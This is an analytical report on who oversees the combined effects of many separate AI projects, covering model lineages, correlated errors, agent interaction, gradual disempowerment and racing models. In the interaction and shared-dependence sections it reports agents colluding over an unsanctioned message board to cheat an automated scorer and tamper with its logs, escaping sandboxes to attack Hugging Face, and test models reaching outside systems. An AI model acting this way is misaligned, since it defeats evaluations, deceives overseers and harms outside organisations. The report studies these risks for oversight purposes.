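# Who Oversees the Combined Effects of Many Uncoordinated AI Research Efforts?

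## What are the combined effects of AI research, and who does the research?

Companies, universities, governments and individual programmers all develop artificial intelligence (AI) without a common plan. They still depend on one another, because they read the same papers, train on much of the same data, build on models that others have published and sell to the same customers. Their work therefore has combined effects, which are results, good or bad, that many AI projects bring about together and that nobody can attribute to any one of them. Law and regulation usually address a particular product or firm, so it is not obvious who, if anyone, is responsible for combined effects.

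AI testing offers a small example of how acceptable projects can combine to cause a problem that nobody chose. A university group writes hard questions to measure how well AI systems reason, and publishes them with the answers so that others can check the work. A company collects text from the public web to train its next system, and the text happens to include those questions and answers. The system can memorise the answers, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on new questions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, lists this among the reasons why AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure it, and notes that the memorising may be unintentional. Test makers have responded by keeping more of their questions private. This protects the tests, but presumably also means that fewer outsiders can check them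 for mistakes.

The system in the example is a model, a program whose behaviour depends much more on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, than on rules written by a programmer. Training sets those numbers by running the model on data, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, adjusting the weights slightly and repeating this an enormous number of times. Compute is the processing work involved, which developers usually count in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and only a handful of organisations can afford the compute to train one. A developer is any organisation or person that trains a model or substantially modifies one, so a student with a rented chip can be a developer.

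Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then run or alter these open-weight models on their own machines. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a short time on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and can teach a model a new language or remove its safeguards. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, such as a web browser. Developers also use models in their own work, often before releasing them and sometimes without ever doing so. This internal deployment matters because a model can write code or produce training data for other models before anyone outside the firm knows it exists.

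In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The company that trained on the test questions loses little when the test stops working, because the harm falls mainly on everyone who relied on the scores.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk used to sort harms into two kinds, misuse and accident. In misuse, a person uses AI for a harmful purpose, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in what is often a much longer chain of causes. They added a third category, structural risk, for harm that arises from the situation in which people make their decisions. Technology can worsen that situation even when it works as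 designed.

Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, the timetables interlocked so tightly that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates how a technology could contribute to a war without being misused or failing.

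The situation can also create pressure to adopt a technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a US defence policymaker who was well aware that autonomous military systems might fail, but still expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. Better engineering would make such a system safer, but it would not remove the reason to field it early.

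Misuse and accidents involve someone, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, whose different conduct would have made the harm much less likely. With structural risk, changing any single participant's conduct leaves the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. The spoiled tests follow the same pattern. If one company carefully removes all known test questions from its training data, its scores may look worse than those of rivals that did not, and anyone who compares the published scores will still be misled.

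Most combined effects are structural in this sense, but when only two projects are involved, either could often have prevented the result by holding back. Some structural risks may not be combined effects, since a single firm's product might unsettle nuclear deterrence without help from any other AI project. A combined effect can also end in an ordinary crime. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model without safeguards has misused it, but the model reached him because one firm published the weights, a stranger removed the safeguards and a website hosted the result, none of them with fraud in mind. The fraudster is still responsible, but calling the effect structural draws attention to the earlier points at which somebody could have stepped in.

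Some of the best things about AI research are also combined effects. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, argues that open models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced capabilities without training every model from scratch. Jensen Huang has an interest in this because he runs Nvidia, the chip designer that has agreed to pay about $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes much the same point about countries that lack large AI industries. With downloadable weights, local developers can adapt a model to local needs and keep sensitive data at home, and the original producer cannot cut them off.

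In 2026, autonomous agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face's systems. "We had to use open models to defend ourselves," Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says in Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026), because closed models were no use for this. The people who worked on those open models were presumably not planning for an attack by another company's agents. An overseer who simply kept AI projects from combining would have prevented this defense as well.

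### Who does the research

Companies build almost all of the leading AI models, and a few companies build most of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies working alone produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, so five firms account for more than half. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, picking models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. The list is not exhaustive and probably favours developers who can pay for the largest training runs, but that bias is tolerable for a question about frontier models.

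Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, and Stanford HAI used a copy from February 2026, so the counts may differ because of their dates. In both counts, the United States and China are far ahead of all other countries.

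Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. According to the panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China 15% and all other countries together 10%. (An AI supercomputer is a large group of specialised chips that work as one machine.) *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same shares for the two leaders, based on a dataset of 500 machines. The largest of these in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. The panel's figures probably come from that dataset. If so, they are about a year and a half old, and the same paper found that performance was doubling every nine months. The panel's figures also omit machines that their owners have kept secret. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but the ranking is unlikely to have changed. The dataset also shows that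 companies' share of the total grew rapidly while the share held by governments and universities shrank.

Fewer firms supply the equipment than use it. The panel names three steps in the supply chain where one company holds 80% or more of the world market: Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines needed to make them.

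Below this small group the numbers are very large. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 English-language AI papers in computer science for 2024, up from roughly 102,000 in 2013. It also counts some 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code. Most are personal experiments that hardly anyone looks at, and only 206,880 have stars from at least ten users. Neither GitHub figure includes projects on the Chinese sites that many Chinese programmers prefer.

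Public models have multiplied even faster than papers. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. By September 2026, Huang was citing more than 18 million users, over 3 million models and 200,000 companies on the platform. Much of the growth consists of modified copies. Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, is the most popular family of open models. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that other people had made more than 300,000 derivatives of it. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's own mid-year figures, puts the number on Hugging Face at 151,448, about half as many. Alibaba may also be counting copies on other sites.

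Few of these models are used much. According to the same summary, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% of repositories (pages that each hold one model) account for 99.2% of all downloads.

### Where oversight can work

Frontier AI development is concentrated enough to monitor, and governments have inspected larger industries. Someone with access to a few dozen developers and their chip suppliers' order books would know about most frontier models and most of the computers that could train new ones.

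Nobody can watch the rest in the same way. Many of the people who modify models have no registered business, and some have no public name. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can neither monitor how others use the model nor intervene against misuse. Downloads are concentrated in 1.5% of the repositories, which helps a little because that is only about 44,000 and software could track them. But a modification with few downloads can still be dangerous, since it needs only one capable user, and a copy that somebody alters and keeps on a private machine appears in no count. Watching only the companies would not be enough, because combined effects can involve both groups, as they did when a university's test questions ended up in a company's training data.

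Oversight can work at four levels: the model, the company, the sector, and the world. An evaluator tests one model for dangerous abilities, usually before release. An auditor examines how a company operates, including its security and internal deployment. A sector-level body looks at all the developers in a country or market together, along with the data and suppliers they share. Global oversight matters because the United States and China together hold about nine tenths of the known large-scale compute, and neither has authority over the other's firms.

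The spoiled tests show why the level matters. An evaluator testing one model sees a high score. The company's auditor might find the test questions in the training data, but would not know whether rival firms had the same problem. Only someone who can compare many developers can establish which tests no longer work and warn everyone who still relies on them.

To oversee combined effects, a body at any level needs regularly updated knowledge of development and deployment across all major developers. It also needs the power to compel information. The panel found that government experts currently receive mostly the test results that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. Finally, the body must be able to act on what it learns, for instance by delaying a release or imposing a penalty.

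Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew up a similar list in 2019. They wrote that shared rules for AI would need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor those lines and political means to punish anyone who crosses them. They treated monitoring as a technical matter, but it is now also a legal one, because companies produce more than nine tenths of notable models and hold most of the facts that an overseer needs. The millions of people who modify open models present a more basic difficulty, because an authority cannot demand reports from people it does not know about.

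## How do separate AI projects produce effects that none of them planned?

Separate AI projects affect one another in four main ways. In recombination, developers build on models and methods that other people have published. In shared dependence, competing firms use the same model or supplier. In interaction, AI agents respond to one another. In accumulation, small changes that seem tolerable one at a time add up to a large one. All four can cause harm even if every system works as its makers intended. Researchers have at least partly measured recombination and shared dependence. For interaction they have one large, well-documented incident, and for accumulation they have mostly arguments.

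### Recombination

Developers rarely build a new model from scratch. They can download open weights and fine-tune them, or merge two models by combining their weights. They can also quantize a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on a cheaper machine. If the weights are secret, they can ask the model many thousands of questions and train a smaller one to imitate its answers, a method called distillation. A licence may forbid some of these steps, but all of them can be done without the original developer's involvement or knowledge.

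Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced how this works on Hugging Face. They used links between the records of 1.86 million models to draw family trees, in which a child is a model that somebody made by altering its parent. One modest tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants over five generations. Granite has 18 direct children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized, and the other 128 models all descend from two of those 18. Some other lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

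Licence conditions tend to loosen as developers build new models from existing ones. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 pairs in which one model was derived from the other, and in 15% of them the derived model had a different licence. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The licence for Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google, bars certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms. Developers who changed that licence most often replaced it with one of two standard licences that contain no such provisions. Some of these changes may have violated the original licence.

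Documentation also shrinks. Most models on the site come with a model card, a page describing the model's purpose, performance and risks. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, and roughly 30% of derived models have cards labeled as automatically generated. Each developer is probably just saving an hour of writing, but someone who downloads a model several generations down may not know what its first developer warned against, and an investigator trying to trace a dangerous model back to its source has less information to work with.

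This is good evidence about how developers label their models but much weaker evidence about how the models behave. Laufer and colleagues compared what developers wrote about their models and did not test whether the descendants were more dangerous. They also counted only the links that developers had logged, so a model distilled from a secret one would usually appear to have no parent. Long lineages also matter less in practice than their number suggests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracked downloads from Hugging Face and found that only 7% went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

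Models that evaluators have judged safe individually can be unsafe when used together, and the people who might notice the problem have different pieces of the information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. One or more intermediate firms, often with less technical skill than the developer, adapt the model. The final user, perhaps a bank, understands the task but may never hear about the weaknesses. A risk that comes from the combination of components may therefore stay hidden until the bank starts using the system. The paper is a legal analysis, partly funded by Microsoft, and includes no data on how often such failures happen.

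*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), takes recombination much further. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. It argues that general ability might first arise from a network of limited agents, a possibility it calls patchwork AGI. Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build AGI and can test it before release.

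For example, a group of AI agents can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent receives the request and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from those filings, and a fourth writes and runs the code that analyses the trends. If enough agents with different skills can find and hire one another, the range of tasks they can handle together may grow until it covers nearly everything people do.

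Tomašev and colleagues expect costs to push businesses toward combining many AI agents. A frontier model is needlessly expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, narrower models and send each task to whichever suits it. Common technical standards make agents from different makers easier to connect by letting them communicate and share tools. A group of connected agents could come to solve problems beyond any single member without anyone intending it, and there might be no clear date when this happened. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for groups that solve such problems routinely.

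Patchwork AGI is a conjecture for now, and Tomašev and colleagues say their proposals concern a future network. Part of their case is already dated. They noted that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. More capable single models reduce the need for a patchwork. The argument from cost still holds, because a cheap specialised model can undercut an expensive general one.

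### Shared dependence

Suppose ten firms use AI to screen incoming files for malicious software, and each system fails on 1% of files. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten systems fail on the same file is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. If all ten firms use the same model, they all fail on the same files, and the probability is 1%. Each firm would measure a 1% failure rate in either case.

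Each file also gets past an average of 0.1 firms in both cases, but the failures cluster differently. With independent systems, about 9.6% of files get past at least one firm, but hardly any get past more than two. With a shared model, 1% of files get past all ten firms and the rest get past none. Sharing a model is therefore better for reducing the number of files that cause trouble anywhere, but far worse if at least one firm must keep working, or if an attacker who finds one successful file can send it to all ten.

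Researchers call this kind of dependence monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Ten real firms would probably fall between the two extremes, since they might buy from several developers whose models resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this resemblance among large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

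On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. Pairs from the same company agreed more than other pairs, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

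Buying from different companies is therefore only partial protection, and it may protect less as models improve. The ten-firm example is still missing a number, because it depends on how often models are wrong at the same time, and this result covers only which wrong answers they give when both are wrong.

Work on forecasting comes closer. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers had ten agents running on the same model bet against one another on 50 questions. They also measured how strongly the errors of two copies of a model go together, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the copies always fail together. The average was about 0.68. A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

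N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. Ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone. That gap is within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that the other nine agents did not improve accuracy.

Different developers' models also err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures are not comparable with the lower one for copies of one model, because the paper defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors,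 even if all they shared was a lack of knowledge. Some of the questions had probably also leaked into the training data.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that all such measurements depend on the baseline chosen. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions if their results were independent. But suppose that 60% of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that on the rest each model is independently right half the time by chance. Each model is still right 80% of the time overall, but their results now match on 80% of questions. An analyst who ignored difficulty would find excess agreement between two models that do not influence each other.

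Someone who needs one of ten systems to work is equally badly off whether the systems all fail because they share training data or because the case is hard. The cause does affect the remedy, though, since switching suppliers will not help if the case is simply hard.

Monoculture can do damage even when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

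When both firms use the algorithm, the second one gets the runner-up from a ranking whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. A human evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion. The algorithm therefore has to be a certain amount better before a firm will give up that opinion. Consider the exact level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method. Write U_H for the expected value of the first hire when that firm uses a human. Write U_AH for the expected value of the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second a human, and U_HH when both used humans. The total value of the two hires is then:

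- both firms use the algorithm: U_H + U_AH
- both firms use humans: U_H + U_HH

The second total is larger because the firm that hires first more often leaves the best candidate for its rival when its method is less accurate. If the algorithm is now slightly better still, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, but both would hire better people if neither used it. Neither firm can discover this from its own accuracy tests, which correctly show that the algorithm is more accurate than the human.

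The theorem depends on assumptions about the errors in rankings, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give natural examples that meet them. It also applies only to a range of accuracies; a sufficiently accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off.

Raghavan has since become less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the common fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. If there are two jobs and three candidates, one candidate will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If the rankings are random, each candidate has the same one-in-three chance of being that person. Firms that share an algorithm do not necessarily reject the same people, because after one firm hires the top candidate, the next may hire the runner-up. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find when everyone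 uses one algorithm. They accept that several algorithms together hold more information than one, but a single system could in principle combine them, though it is unclear whether that is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a related kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave.

Kim and colleagues ran simulations with real résumés and found that firms' use of similar language models can both harm and help applicants. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. But when each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found a job got employers they liked better if all the firms used the same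 model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers. The firms did worst with a single shared model and best with the latest models from different companies, whose greater accuracy outweighed their similarity.

Results from hiring are a poor reason to relax about many organisations sharing the same model in security, power grids or hospitals. The defence of this monoculture is convincing for hiring because the number of jobs is fixed, so when one applicant is rejected, another can get the job. But a malicious file that gets past one firm does not make the next firm any safer, and the total damage has no fixed limit.

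Firms can also share an outside tester. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached the public internet and compromised outside organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the tests in all three cases involved a firm called Irregular. The developers blamed a misconfiguration. According to ComplexDiscovery, an online trade publication, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, in three incidents, where its models had reached outside systems. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, so the models may have mistaken real networks for part of the exercise.

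Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Two of the company's rivals report the same trouble with the same contractor, Irregular, so this looks like more than one company's rare accident. Irregular's other customers might reasonably want to know whether it happened to them too. Irregular later published what it called key findings, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that these contained nothing new and omitted the total number of incidents.

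Two other incidents from 2026 should not go on this list without more evidence. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those agents escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), whereas Irregular said that its cases involved no such escape. In the other, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes this incident without connecting it to Irregular.

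Researchers have measured the correlations between models and modelled the harm to joint decisions in normal conditions. Observers have seen one case of several developers failing through the same contractor.

### Interaction

Two AI systems can cause problems together even if they share no code, data or supplier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of interacting AI systems into three types. In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but get in each other's way, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. In conflict, agents have different goals and reach a result worse for both than a compromise would have been. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that harms someone else, for instance when two shops' pricing agents learn to keep prices high although neither owner asked for this.

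The distinction matters because reducing one type of risk can increase another. Agents that communicate freely will find it easier to avoid collisions, but also to fix prices. A regulator who simply required more communication between agents, or less, would reduce one of these risks and increase the other.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies similar ideas to particular industries. A systemic risk is the risk that failures spread through a whole system or build up across it. In one of the paper's scenarios, AI agents trade electricity on a smart grid. If many agents respond to a low price by buying at once, the price jumps, and they may all sell again. Each agent's response is reasonable, and a test of any one of them would find nothing wrong. Darius and colleagues also describe how such agents could drift into collusion. These are constructed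 scenarios, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

The best evidence from real systems is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which occurred while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they developed a universal way to cheat on the exercises. Over the following days they worked together to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their apparent motive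 was to find out how the scorer worked.

This looks like what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, since the agents cooperated to defeat a test they were supposed to take separately. An evaluator who watched one agent in one sandbox would presumably have learned little about a group of this size. Tomašev and colleagues had warned in general terms that harmful group behaviour may not be predictable from what is known about each agent.

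The account is unusually well sourced. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. But six days is a short time to study 70,000 messages, and OpenAI controlled the premises and the records. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so even a complete record of what agents wrote would be an imperfect guide to what they did.

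Biometric Update reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how humans could lose control of AI. It is a less clear warning about uncoordinated projects, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had the authority to separate them properly or switch them off. If the agents had come from 20 developers, no single company could have done either. The incident also happened during a test, before the system reached customers.

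Agents from different developers will probably interact more often. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents will form their own economic layer, which could arise by design or spontaneously. If it arises spontaneously and nothing separates it from the rest of the economy, AI agents will buy and sell alongside people. They point out that it would then be hard to establish who was responsible for a bad outcome, because so many parties would have contributed to it. The evidence for interaction on that scale still comes from models or conjecture. Large-scale cooperation among one developer's agents has been observed once, which shows that it is possible.

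### Accumulation

Some combined effects may be so gradual that they produce no incident for anyone to investigate. Laufer and colleagues measured a small case in which thousands of developers each write a little less about their models, and the documentation of a whole model family becomes thinner. The more serious worry is that institutions people depend on could weaken in a similar way.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. On the decisive route, a single overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, such as a takeover by an AI system far more capable than any human. On the accumulative route, many lesser harms weaken society until it cannot withstand a shock that it would once have survived. For example, faked recordings might make people distrust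 the news. A government then finds it harder to reach the public during a cyberattack on the power supply, so the attack does more damage and leaves less money and goodwill for the next emergency. The harms in this example build up even though no developer has built anything that could destroy a civilisation.

An obvious objection is that slow harms leave time for courts, voters and engineers to respond, and that people have adapted to disruptive technologies before. Kasirzadeh's argument partly avoids this objection because the harms she has in mind damage trust and political institutions, which people would use to make repairs. But she would still need to show that the damage will outpace the repairs, and a list of plausible harms does not establish that.

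It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the idea, because almost any bad news about AI fits an account in which many different harms add up, and there is no agreed level at which the total becomes existential. Darius and colleagues say that ranking algorithms and the spread of opinions on social media have steadily increased polarisation, but after years of study researchers still disagree about how much of it the algorithms caused. Many of the individual harms Kasirzadeh describes are documented, but the claim that they will combine into a catastrophe remains a conjecture.

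*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need humans. An employer has to offer wages and tolerable conditions because it cannot operate without workers. A government needs people to pay taxes and serve in its army, which gives it a reason to listen to them even between elections. Culture has also depended on people to create it and pass it on. If AI takes over more of this work, the institutions can keep functioning while paying less attention to what people want.

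The steps reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs many workers can use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it. A government that collects most of its revenue from such companies has more reason to listen to them and less to listen to citizens. AI-written news and entertainment may make the new arrangement seem normal. At every stage, replacing a person with a machine can be sensible for whoever makes the decision, and those who refuse fall behind their competitors. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, even if no AI system ever disobeyed its owner or tried to seize power.

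Critics can point out that people would have AI on their side too. A voter with a loyal, expert AI adviser might understand a tax bill better than most legislators do today, and could notice early that people were losing influence. This would help a great deal if the problem were ignorance, but less if everyone could see what was happening and no firm or country could stop first without falling behind.

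Another objection is that states already look after many people whom they do not need as workers. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work and pay relatively little tax on wages. The comparison is imperfect, since pensioners vote, have working relatives and live in economies that still run on human labour. But it shows that political rights and moral commitments can protect people who have little economic power. Evidence from oil-rich states is mixed. Many depend little on taxing their citizens and respond poorly to them, which fits the theory. Norway is an exception, probably in part because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If so, the strength of political institutions before the income arrives may matter most.

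The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people's loss of power would be permanent. Workers would plausibly lose bargaining power if machines could do their jobs, but it is harder to show that people who still had the vote, the courts and legal ownership of the machines could never reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that those powers would weaken too, but nobody has observed AI causing this.

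Parts of the theory can still be measured. Economists could track how much of national income goes to wages and how much government revenue comes from taxing them, and political scientists could test whether governments become less responsive as those shares fall. One year's figures would be of little use, so the same people would have to collect them in the same way for a decade or more and separate the effect of AI from other changes over that time.

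## What stops developers from limiting the combined effects on their own?

Developers could prevent some combined effects by slowing down, holding back a release or warning one another. Four obstacles make this less likely. Competition rewards developers who take less care, and one mistaken developer can undo the caution of all the others. A developer that holds back also bears the whole burden of doing so, while most of the benefit goes to other people. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. These obstacles have different remedies, though people often group them together as "the AI race".

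### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a competition to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

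A team that builds a working AI gets 1, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The expected cost of this is ε/n. Teams stop cutting their precautions when the gain equals the cost:

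se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

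| What each team knows | Probability of disaster, two teams | Probability of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The exact percentages mean little because nobody knows the right numbers to use for AI. Surprisingly, though, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it would probably lose otherwise, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead.

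The pattern has exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

These results complicate the case for a body with an overall view of AI development. Such a body might push the closest rivals to take more risks if it published a ranking of developers by capability. The model gives no reason to expect this if a regulator keeps the ranking confidential, because a regulator is not in the race.

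Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, came to a more favourable view of openness. In the earlier model the highest score always wins, but real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the weaker of two states win some of the time. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first one wins with probability

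exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead matters. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 20.

In one set of calculations, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when small leads mattered less (m below 6) and more dangerous when they mattered more (m above 6). If small leads matter little, a state gains little by cutting its precautions, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop trying to catch up. If they decide the race, two states that learn they are close both have a strong reason to take risks.

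Secrecy can also make a country think it is further behind than it is. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its production of long-range missiles, and the United States believed the claims and rushed to build its own. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race fits the other half of the theory, since the United States sped up its satellite programme after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence for it.

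Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. The market looks fairly indecisive now, because several companies sell frontier models and a lead of a few months has not driven the others out. That could change if the leading model greatly sped up work on its successor. Developers act on what they believe about the race, so exaggerated talk of a finish line could lead them to cut precautions even if no finish line exists.

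Both models probably overstate the pressure because they assume that precautions never help a team win. In practice, a company can win customers by selling a more reliable product. A weak competitor may also have little reason to be reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of competition between states, finds that a lagging state with limited capability does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

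### One release is enough

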